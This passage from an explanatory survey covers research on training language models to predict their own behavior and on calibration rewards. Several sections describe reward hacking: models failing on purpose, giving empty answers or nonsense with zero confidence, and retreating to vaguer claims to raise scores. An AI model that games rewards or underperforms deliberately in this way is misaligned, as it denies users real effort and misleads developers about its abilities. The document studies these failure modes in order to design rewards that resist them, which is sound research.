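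Binder and colleagues reply that a capable second model would learn such simple rules too, but the second models still did worse. This is a good answer for the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but a weaker one for the test with Claude's answers, where the researchers compared a single model's predictions with its old and new behavior.

### The old record and the new measurements

Blandfort and Pawar examined these problems more directly. They first showed that models start out with little knowledge specific to themselves. They asked 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. When a model read only a description of the situation, its predictions about itself correlated with its behavior at 0.04, while its predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with its behavior at 0.16. When the model saw the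 exact test questions, these correlations were 0.24 and 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated with its behavior even more strongly, at 0.35.

They then tried to teach four models about themselves. They chose a tendency that differs between models, so that general knowledge of AI assistants would not help much. Anthropic has published questions that ask a model whether it agrees with various statements. In some questions "yes" endorses a behavior, and in others "no" does. If a model endorses taking risks 70% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer and 50% of the time when "no" is, its acquiescence gap, which measures its leaning toward "yes", is 20 points. Models endorse a given behavior at similar rates, but their gaps are barely related.

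Blandfort and Pawar built three sets of training data from each model's own answers:

- Rates: the prompt shows several questions of one kind and asks how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer is the measured rate, such as 83.
- Deviations: the prompt shows similar questions but asks how many more or fewer times the model would say "yes" than a typical model. The correct answer is the difference from the average of other models, such as −17.
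- Single answers: 30,000 questions in the style of Binder and colleagues, each about one property of the model's next response to one prompt.

The table shows results after one round of training on rates, measured on 40 categories of questions held out of training. The first three columns of numbers are correlations between a model's predictions and a measured gap, and measurement noise limits them to about 0.98. "Drift" is how far training moved the model's gap. The gap is a difference between two rates, so a drift of 0.269 is a shift of about 27 percentage points.

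| Model | Before training | After training, against the old record | After training, against new measurements | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.042 |

The more a model drifted, the more its score depended on which measurements the researchers used. After training, the score against the old record and the score against the new behavior differ by 0.198 for Llama, 0.098 for Qwen and less than 0.01 for the other two models. The size of the drift doesn't predict which score will be higher. Qwen's predictions fitted the old record better than its new behavior, so a developer who kept using the old record would overrate its self-knowledge. Llama's predictions fitted its new behavior better, even though the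 researchers measured that behavior on only 100 items, which adds noise that should lower the correlation. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but their numbers support that description better for Qwen.

DeepSeek drifted least but reached only about 0.72 on both measures, because it had learned the record less well than Gemma. A developer who finds no drift therefore knows that the record is still true, but must also check whether the model learned it.

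### An outside predictor as a control

New measurements can't show whether a model learned about itself or became easier to predict. To separate the two, Blandfort and Pawar used the outside predictor mentioned earlier, the average behavior of other models. This predictor's score can rise only if the tested model has come to behave more like the others.

They applied the control to the demographic bias test, whose questions were not in the training data. For each model trained on rates or deviations, the table shows how much of the gain remains after subtracting the outside predictor's gain. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

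| Model | Training data | Gain of self-reports | Gain of outside predictor | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Rates | 0.218 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Rates | 0.408 | 0.119 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Rates | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rates | 0.040 | −0.095 | 0.135 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Deviations | 0.635 | 0.232 | 0.403 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Deviations | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.108 |
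| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

Training Llama on single answers (the Binder-style data) improved its self-reports on this test, but the outside predictor improved just as much, so the remaining gain was about zero. Without this control, the whole improvement would have looked like self-knowledge.

The remaining gains are evidence of some learning, especially for Gemma, but they need careful interpretation. DeepSeek's gain of 0.135 after training on rates comes mostly from the outside predictor getting worse, since DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.040. If a model's behavior becomes less typical, the outside predictor does worse, and this change in behavior shows up in the subtraction as self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar call the subtraction uninterpretable for one comparison with Llama, in which the outside predictor's score fell from 0.70 to 0.53.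 In their fuller set of results, they leave Llama and Qwen out of the bias test because the models' behavior there was too unreliable to score. Llama's 0.092 is therefore a rough estimate.

The gains were also narrow. Training on rates raised Gemma's self-report correlation on the bias test from 0 to 0.41, but the correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 on a sycophancy test. Across the four evaluations scored before and after training, Gemma's average correlation rose only from 0.03 to 0.07.

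An average of other models can detect that a model has become more predictable only if it did so by becoming more typical. A model that began to answer "yes" to nearly everything would be very easy to predict, but it might move away from the average. To detect this change, the developer would need an outside predictor that has seen the trained model's own recent answers.

### Predicting one answer and describing a habit

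Blandfort and Pawar found that training on single answers improved accuracy on single prompts from kinds of behavior they had kept out of training. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always naming the most common answer. The accuracy of a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. These gains are larger than those Binder and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

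The same training taught the models almost nothing about their general tendencies. The average correlation between self-reports and behavior across evaluations went from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama, 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen3-30B, 0.03 to −0.03 for Gemma and 0.02 to 0.04 for DeepSeek. When the models saw the exact test questions, Llama's correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.50, Qwen's hardly changed, and Gemma's and DeepSeek's fell.

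For the animal-naming model from earlier, this is like the difference between asking which animal it would name in reply to a particular prompt and asking how often it says "cat" in general. Llama became much better at answering the first kind of question, but an auditor usually needs answers to the second kind.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain these results. When a model reads a prompt, the beginnings of its response already exist in its internal activations, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate across many situations depends on the weights as a whole and isn't present in the processing of any single prompt, so fine-tuning can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number. These associations would work for the types of question in the training data and fail for others, which is what happened.

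Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis's predictions. One is that a model should estimate its rate more accurately by predicting its answer to each question separately and averaging than by reading all the questions at once and stating a rate. Researchers could also train a simple classifier to read a model's rates from its activations, which would show whether the model has the information but fails to report it.

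### Predicting the effect of editing a prompt

Two studies from 2026 train models on a more useful kind of self-prediction, in which the model states whether its answer would change if someone edited the prompt. The prediction identifies what influenced the answer, such as a hint from the user, and anyone can check it by making the edit. Only one of the studies measured the model's behavior again after training.

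*Introspective Coupling* trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on a record of its own answers with and without a cue. In one dataset the cue was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. In another it was the framing of a moral dispute in the first or third person, and in a third it was a stated role for the user, such as a sex-education teacher, that might affect whether the model refused. The researchers fine-tuned the model to state how its answer would change without the cue, and added a penalty for moving its ordinary answers away from the original ones.

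The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, so the old record and the new behavior disagreed on some questions. On these questions, the trained model's explanations matched its new behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in the three datasets, even though every training example came from the old record. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old record better. On the multiple-choice questions, the model's answers with and without the hint still matched its original answers about 86% of the time during training with the penalty, compared with about 54% without the penalty.

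The researchers checked whether the behavior had merely become easier to explain. The answers stayed varied, and the model recognized when removing the hint would change its answer and when it wouldn't. The researchers also trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first trained model's new behavior and explanations. The copy matched those explanations 78.5% of the time, as often as the first model matched the original ones. So the new behavior was no easier to learn, and the first model explained it better than the copy did.

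They also found signs that the model's answers and explanations share an internal mechanism. When they replaced some of its activations with those from another prompt, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 for the original model.

It is still unclear why explanations follow behavior. The researchers suspected that this happens only if the training labels stay mostly true of the model as it changes. They generated new labels at every training step and made a chosen share of them false. Explanations followed the model's behavior when at least 70% of the labels were true and became poor when 60% or fewer were, which supports this idea. But raising the learning rate made the model drift much further from its labels, and its explanations then followed the new behavior even more closely relative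 to the old. The effect also disappeared under LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, unless that set was fairly large. Developers can't assume that explanations will keep up with drift, particularly after fine-tuning with methods like LoRA.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of behavior. An AI investigator looked through a model's responses for something unexpected, then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behavior occurred with each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions from investigations like this, each about whether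 a particular edit would change its behavior.

The training also worked in a setting it had not included, where users stated their own opinion about a moral dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said its answer would change if the opinion were removed. Afterwards it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations without this training, were 67% and 12%.

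These scores compare the trained model's predictions with the effects of edits on the original model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model whose behavior has shifted is therefore being asked to explain a different model. To address this, they limited the drift rather than running the edits on the trained model. In a variant of the training, they penalized Qwen3-8B for any change in the probabilities it gave to the next word in ordinary conversations. Its behavior then changed about as little as it would from storing its weights at lower precision. Its score on predicting the effects of edits did not improve.

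The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted the effects of edits on Qwen as accurately as Qwen did. The same was true with the roles reversed. This doesn't prove that the models lack self-knowledge, and the researchers suggest that a broader task may need more data before models show an advantage at predicting themselves. But learning how a model of this kind tends to respond is enough to explain the accuracy they obtained, and stable behavior alone did not produce such an advantage.

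The penalty is still useful. With it, a developer could train a model to explain itself after all other training is complete, with little effect on the behavior that the earlier training produced, so the record would stay accurate for longer. The developer would still have to run a sample of the edits on the final model before relying on the explanations.

### Repeating the training until the record is true

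If one round of training makes the record out of date, the developer can make a new record and train again. Blandfort and Pawar describe a round as a function, G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M)), in which the developer measures the behavior of model M and fine-tunes the original model, M₀, on that record. The first round produces G(M₀), and the second consists of fine-tuning M₀ on a record of G(M₀)'s behavior. Starting from the original model each time prevents changes from accumulating across rounds.

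The goal is a fixed point, a model whose behavior after training matches its training record. Suppose the original model says "yes" to 60% of certain questions, and fine-tuning it on a record with rate r produces a model that says "yes" at the rate 0.2 + 0.5r. Training on the 60% record produces a rate of 50%. Training the original model on a 50% record produces 45%, the third round produces 42.5%, and the rates approach 40%. The gap between the record and the trained model's behavior halves each round because a change in the record changes the behavior by only half as much. If the behavior changed by more than the record did, the gap would grow each round.

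In the example, the process settles on a model that says "yes" 40% of the time instead of 60%. Its record is true, but the model isn't the one the developer wanted to describe. The drift may instead come from the format of the training and not depend on the numbers in the record. In that case, the second record is already correct and no further round is needed. A single round of results isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

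Even a true record is no guarantee that the model has learned it, as DeepSeek's scores show.

No published study appears to have repeated the rounds until the behavior stopped changing. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. *Introspective Coupling* in effect ran a second by training a fresh copy of the original model on the first trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy's behavior shifted again, and its explanations matched the shifted behavior better than they matched the new record. The copy matched its record no more closely than the first trained model had matched the original one. Two rounds are too few to tell whether further rounds would converge, and the researchers were testing a different question.

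Another option is to replace the record continuously. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that collects new decisions and explanations from the model at each training step. It calculates which parts of the prompt influenced the decisions, and rewards explanations for mentioning those parts and omitting the others. The labels are therefore at most one step out of date. But the reward again depends on behavior that the training can change, so a developer using such a method should apply the reward only to the explanations.

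## Rewarding confidence and correctness together

When a model predicts its own behavior, a developer can reward the prediction without rewarding the behavior. This is harder with stated confidence, because developers usually want the same training run to improve the answers. The model then predicts whether its answer is right while controlling how good the answer is. For any given answer, a workable reward has to be highest on average when the model states its confidence honestly, and it also has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

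### Why rewarding calibration alone encourages failure

Suppose the Brier score is the whole reward, so a model that states confidence c receives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. On a question it would get right 70% of the time, an honest model states 0.7, and its expected reward is −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0, it receives 0, the maximum reward. An honest attempt earns as much only when the model is certain to be right. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, with an expected reward of −0.61 for the honest attempt and 0 for the deliberate failure.

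Damani and colleagues ran this experiment on a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They continued the training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model came to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero. It still had a perfect 0.00 for both Brier score and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within ten bands of confidence.

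The damage can also be partial. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, trained two models on mathematics, science and logic questions with only the Brier score as a reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.2% to 13.1%, while training on correctness alone raised it to 45.9%. Qwen2.5VL-7B-Instruct improved from 45.3% to 55.0%, but training on correctness alone raised it to 66.6%. The Brier score rewards accuracy on questions that a model gets right more than half of the time, because the penalty p(1 − p) shrinks as p rises above 0.5. A developer who looked only at the Qwen model would see better accuracy and much better calibration than before, and might not notice that the correctness reward would have raised accuracy by nearly 12 more points.

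### How much a right answer must earn

The obvious repair is to add a reward of 1 for a right answer. Let k be the weight on the Brier score. The model then receives 1 − k(1 − c)² if it is right and −kc² if it is wrong. If it states its true chance of being right, c, it expects

c[1 − k(1 − c)²] − (1 − c)kc² = c − kc(1 − c).

The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the familiar penalty for uncertainty. A model that deliberately fails and reports confidence 0 still earns 0, whatever the value of k.

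The slope of this expression is 1 − k + 2kc, which has its minimum, 1 − k, at c = 0. If k is at most 1, the expected reward therefore always rises with the chance of being right, which is the best-effort property. If k is above 1, the expected reward first falls below zero as c increases from 0, so on hard questions the model gets more reward by failing.

With k = 2, a model that would get a question right 30% of the time and states 0.3 receives 1 − 2(0.7)² = 0.02 for a right answer and −2(0.3)² = −0.18 for a wrong one. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12. Failing on purpose and stating 0 earns 0, which is better by 0.12. In general, a model that states its true chance c of being right earns c − 2c(1 − c) = c(2c − 1) on average, so the break-even point is 50%. With a logarithmic score at full weight, which gives 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one,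 the break-even point is about 65%.

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at a hard question and at an easier one. Deliberate failure earns 0 in every row.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 70% chance of being right | Failure pays better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 100% |
| Correctness alone | 0.30 | 0.70 | never |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1/3 | 0.23 | 0.63 | never |
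| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 0.09 | 0.49 | never |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | −0.12 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, full weight | −0.31 | 0.09 | 65% |

Tan and colleagues describe a mixed strategy in which the model can raise its expected reward by answering seriously on some attempts and writing nonsense on the rest. With k = 2, a model with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 when it states 20%. If it writes nonsense half of the time, its chance falls to 10%, and stating 10% raises its expected reward to −0.08. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a calibration test would not detect the change.

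Damani and colleagues prove that k = 1 is safe, and their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses that value. They show that the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right, and that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

They also give a general condition for the second part of the theorem. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer turns out right or wrong. The second part holds exactly when S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. At low confidence, a right answer incurs a larger penalty than a wrong one, so the reward must be at least as large as the difference. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1.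 For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward is large enough.

### Conditions that cover every reward of this kind

In all these formulas, the bonus for being right is a constant. Tan and colleagues also let it depend on confidence, and consider any pair of smooth functions, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They ask for three properties:

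- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls, so confidence raises the stakes in both directions.
- Propriety: stating the true probability gives the best expected reward.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

Checking these properties is easier than it looks. If the model states c and its true chance is p, it expects pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c). For this to be highest at c = p, its derivative must be zero there, so pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0. Rearranged, this means that a single function determines both rewards, apart from constants:

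h(c) = f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c.

The function h must never be positive. Where h is zero, small changes in confidence don't affect the reward, and the more negative h is near c, the more a misstatement there lowers the reward. For the Brier score with weight k, h is −2k everywhere. Interpretability follows from this constraint, since f′ and g′ have the right signs whenever h is zero or negative.

Whether the reward encourages best effort depends on its constants. An honest model's expected reward is cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c), and because the reward is proper, the slope of this expression is f(c) − g(c). A better chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward exactly where f(c) is greater than g(c). Since f rises and g falls with confidence, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so the designer need only check that f(0) ≥ g(0). With k = 2, the reward fails this test because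 f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0. With k = 1, it just passes because both are 0.

The same rewards can be derived from an exam that allows blank answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a student should answer only if the chance of being right is at least 75%.

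A grader can apply many such exams to one question, each with its own threshold t and weight. The model states its confidence c once, and the grader counts it as answering on every exam where t is below c and abstaining on the rest. If the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t), the total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. If all thresholds have equal weight, the total is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

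They prove that every reward with the three properties (in the weak form that permits ties) is a weighted combination of such exams, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. A designer therefore chooses how much weight to give each confidence threshold and how large a flat bonus to add for a right answer.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs to make some questions much harder. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. When the reward was for correctness alone, the model almost always stated a confidence above 0.9, and its calibration error was 0.37. RLCR cut the error to 0.03, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%. In a similar experiment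 on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy went from 72.9% to 72.7%.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. RLCR's calibration carried over less well to new kinds of question. On six other datasets, RLCR reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.21, which still leaves a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

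Tan and colleagues compared many rewards on the same models, mainly Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct. They too removed paragraphs from HotpotQA questions, and recorded accuracy at each difficulty level. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | Both relevant paragraphs | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
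| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic, full weight | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on the easiest questions, 45% on the middle group and 54% on the hardest. This matches the derivation, since harder questions are more likely to fall below the break-even point. The logarithmic score did more harm, as expected from its higher break-even point.

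The break-even point does not predict every result. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, the k = 2 reward cut accuracy to almost zero, from a starting level of 39% to 53% depending on difficulty. On BigMath, another math set, the same reward did almost no harm, even on the hardest third of the problems, where the model was right only about 32% of the time and would have earned more reward by failing.

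A possible explanation is that early in training the model can't yet tell easy problems from hard ones, so it in effect makes one decision for all of them. It was right about two-thirds of the time on BigMath, above the break-even point, and less than half the time on DeepMath-103K. In HotpotQA, the model can see that a question is harder when paragraphs are missing, which would let it fail selectively. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs.

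Giving the logarithmic score a weight of 0.19 is a practical fix for designers who want to keep it. In these experiments the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted 0 to 1/202, or about 0.5%, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The largest possible penalty was therefore ln 202, about 5.3. Dividing the score by that number, which gives the weight of about 0.19, keeps the penalty at or below the reward of 1 for a right answer, so the model gains nothing by failing within the range of confidence it can state. Accuracy stayed level with that of the correctness-only model on all four datasets.

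Damani and colleagues also found that the logarithmic score caused problems in some settings but apparently not in others. In a small test, the model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or answer −1 if unsure. Even good predictions are usually wrong in this task. With the full-weight logarithmic score, the model soon answered −1 with confidence 0 nearly every time, while the model trained with k = 1 kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time.

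On HotpotQA, their logarithmic reward gave 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and they saw no sign of hacking. But all the test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, whereas two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. If the model had learned to give up on questions with missing paragraphs, this test would have shown little of it.

Passing all three conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either, because they set the direction of the incentive but not its size. The Brier-log hybrid passes them, yet on DeepMath-103K the model reached only 33%, 23% and 29% accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems with it, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% when rewarded for correctness alone. The likely reason is that the hybrid gives a weak incentive to try. At a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt is worth only 0.05 under the hybrid, compared with 0.09 at k = 1 and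 0.30 for correctness alone.

### Leaning toward over- or underconfidence

Every strictly proper reward has its highest expected value at honest confidence, but these rewards differ in how much they penalize overstated and understated confidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Under the k = 1 reward, stating either 90% or 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.01. Under the Brier-log hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by about 0.039 and stating 70% by about 0.019, so a model that is unsure of its accuracy does better to understate it.

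Tan and colleagues arrange rewards on a spectrum according to this asymmetry. It starts with the reward for correctness alone, which does not penalize overconfidence. Next is a family of rewards that penalize understatement more than overstatement, followed by the k = 1 reward in the middle, a family with the opposite bias, and finally the hybrid. They trained three small models, covering seven combinations of model and dataset. Average confidence fell relative to accuracy along the spectrum in all but one combination, in which the model often broke the required output format.

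A reward's lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence matters because a model with limited capacity or brief training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum. A designer who is more worried about overconfident errors than needless doubt, as in medical advice, could choose a reward from the underconfident end. The hybrid's result on DeepMath-103K suggests that the most underconfident reward is a risky choice, but the milder rewards in that family reduced accuracy much less.

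### Other ways to protect accuracy

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied search agents, which are models that query a search engine before they answer. They were concerned that at k = 1, a right answer with confidence 0 gets no more reward than a wrong one. Their margin-separated reward is 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a right answer with confidence c and −β₂c² for a wrong one, so every right answer gets at least 1 and no wrong answer gets more than 0.

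If a model is right with probability p, it maximizes this reward by stating a confidence of β₁p/(β₁p + β₂(1 − p)). This equals p only when β₁ = β₂. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model that is right half of the time would maximize its reward by stating 67%. When both weights equal β, dividing the whole reward by 1 + β gives the earlier formula with k = β/(1 + β), so the margin-separated reward with equal weights is the RLCR reward with a smaller weight on the Brier score. For example, β = 0.5 corresponds to k = 1/3.

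Xuan and colleagues also tested k = 1/3, and the two rewards gave similar results for the smallest model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 |

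The rewards with a margin preserved accuracy, but the model remained badly overconfident. The k = 1 reward gave far better calibration but halved accuracy, although in theory the model should earn more reward by making an honest effort to answer correctly. Xuan and colleagues regard this as reward hacking.

C3RL, a method by Yang and colleagues, takes account of what the model could do before training. The original model first answers each question ten times, and the researchers label the question as always right, always wrong or mixed. During training, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. It also states its confidence from 1 to 10, and gains β if it states more than 5 and is right, or 5 or less and is wrong. Otherwise it loses β. Finally, it gains α for a right answer to a question it always got wrong before, and loses α for a wrong answer to one it always got right.

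This confidence reward has only two levels, so a model that states 6 earns the same as one that states 10, which doesn't help a designer who needs exact probabilities. It can also reward deliberate failure. If the model's chance p of answering correctly is below 50%, it does best to state low confidence, and its expected reward is p + β(1 − 2p). Failing on purpose earns β, so trying is better only if β is less than 0.5. The α term raises the reward for right answers and so allows a larger β, but it doesn't apply to mixed questions, which make up nearly two-thirds of the training set.

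In the experiments, the α term improved calibration for one model and accuracy for the other. It reduced Qwen2.5VL-7B's calibration error on the researchers' own test set from 0.119 to 0.076, while accuracy fell by half a point. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 47.3% to 49.1% but made calibration slightly worse. Averaged over three text test sets, C3RL matched RLCR's accuracy on the Qwen model with a lower calibration error (0.107 against 0.163). On the Llama model, C3RL was more accurate than RLCR (50.1% against 46.7%) but less well calibrated (0.159 against 0.112).

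**Training the reasoning and the confidence separately.** A designer can also use the calibration reward to update only the part of the output where the model states its confidence. The reward then doesn't reinforce wrong answers. Pres and colleagues similarly updated only a model's rules about itself. Damani and colleagues tried this approach on a model they had already trained for correctness, using the Brier score to update only the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas training on the whole output had reduced it to zero.

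The calibration error was 0.08, which is good, but the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, its confidence was higher for the right answer only about 53% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may support each other.

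They also trained a second model to estimate whether the first one's answers were right, which completely separates answering from judging the answers. On HotpotQA, the second model did nearly as well as RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.07 and a 66% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. It was weaker on the other datasets, and running two large models takes a lot of compute.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also argue for separating the two in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. As Tan and colleagues describe it, their reward is the negative of the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The smoothing is essential because an absolute difference from a single outcome of 1 or 0 encourages exaggeration, as in the example of the weather forecast. If the smoothed measure accurately estimates the model's chance of being right, an honest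 statement earns zero, the highest possible reward, at any level of accuracy, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. But the reward is not a proper scoring rule, so how honest the model becomes depends on how good that estimate is.

### Gaming or a fault in the optimization

A model can also become miscalibrated under a sound reward if the training algorithm doesn't follow the reward exactly. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the results of random events, including biological experiments. Models trained with GRPO, which compares several outputs for one prompt, became overconfident even though the reward was proper. Models trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms made well-calibrated predictions.

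The cause is a step in the standard version of GRPO that divides each output's relative reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and the model's sampled forecasts are evenly split between 75% and 85%. With the Brier score, the two forecasts should do equally well:

- When the event happens, the penalties are 0.0625 and 0.0225, so the higher forecast is better by 0.04.
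- When it doesn't, the penalties are 0.5625 and 0.7225, so the lower forecast is better by 0.16.

The first case is four times as common, but the second counts four times as much, so on average the pushes cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages the same size. The higher forecast then gains in 80% of comparisons and loses the same amount in the other 20%, so training pushes the forecast up toward certainty. If the event has a chance below 50%, training pushes the forecast down.

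The same can happen with stated confidence when the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong. Bereket and Leskovec fixed the problem by removing the division. Damani et al. and Tan et al. also trained without it, so this artifact can't explain their results.

A developer can tell gaming from a fault in the optimization by calculating how much reward the trained model earns. A model that games a reward earns more than an honest one would. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone clearly gamed its reward, since it reached the maximum. If the trained model earns less than another available model would under the same reward, something went wrong in training.

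The same check applies to the search agents of Xuan and colleagues. At k = 1, the average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B trained with that reward earned 0.223 − 0.091 = 0.132. The same model trained with the margin-separated reward would have earned 0.455 − 0.303 = 0.152 under the k = 1 formula. Across their three models and three test sets, the margin-trained agent would have earned more in seven of nine comparisons. In those seven, the k = 1 agents gave up accuracy that would have raised their reward, so "reward hacking" is probably the wrong description of most of these results.

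A more likely cause is that the agents started out very overconfident. On questions they got wrong, search agents trained only for correctness had an average confidence of about 0.95. Suppose an agent with a 30% chance of being right states 95%. With k = 1, its expected reward is about −0.33, compared with 0 for giving up with confidence 0 and 0.09 for an honest attempt. Giving up is an improvement and is easy to find. Once the agent always states 0, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one, so training no longer pushes it to try. The best-effort property protects a model that already reports its confidence honestly, which these agents did not.

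A smaller k gives more protection here. An agent that always claims certainty gets more reward by trying than by giving up only if its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 25% for k = 1/3. This fits the result that the smaller weight preserved accuracy. The trap is not inevitable even at k = 1, where Tan and colleagues' models kept their accuracy on questions they got right only a fifth of the time. A developer could also start with a small k and raise it toward 1 as the stated confidence becomes more accurate, though none of these experiments tested this.

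## When the model chooses what to claim or whether to answer

The rewards in the previous section assume that someone else sets the question and that the grader accepts only one answer to it. Under the RLCR reward, an answer with honest confidence p earns p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. This encourages best effort when only one answer is accepted, but when the grader accepts answers at several levels of detail, the model can earn more by giving a less detailed answer that is more likely to be right.

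Suppose a user asks when an event happened and the model is 90% sure that it was 1954. Answering "1954" earns 0.81 on average. If the grader also accepts "in the twentieth century", and the model is 99% sure of that, the vaguer answer earns 0.98. The model reports its confidence honestly in both cases. Damani and colleagues closed this loophole on HotpotQA by accepting only answers that matched a reference word for word.

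A model with more freedom over its answers can raise its score in three ways without learning anything about itself:

- Easier claims: it says something else that it is surer of, or repeats what it has already said.
- Vaguer claims: it keeps to the subject but gives less detail.
- Abstention: it says that it doesn't know, or leaves the claim out.

All three can be the right thing to do. A model that is unsure of a drug dose should say so. They become gaming when the model knows enough to give the answer the user needs, but a safer answer gets a higher reward.

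### Averaging, adding and charging for errors
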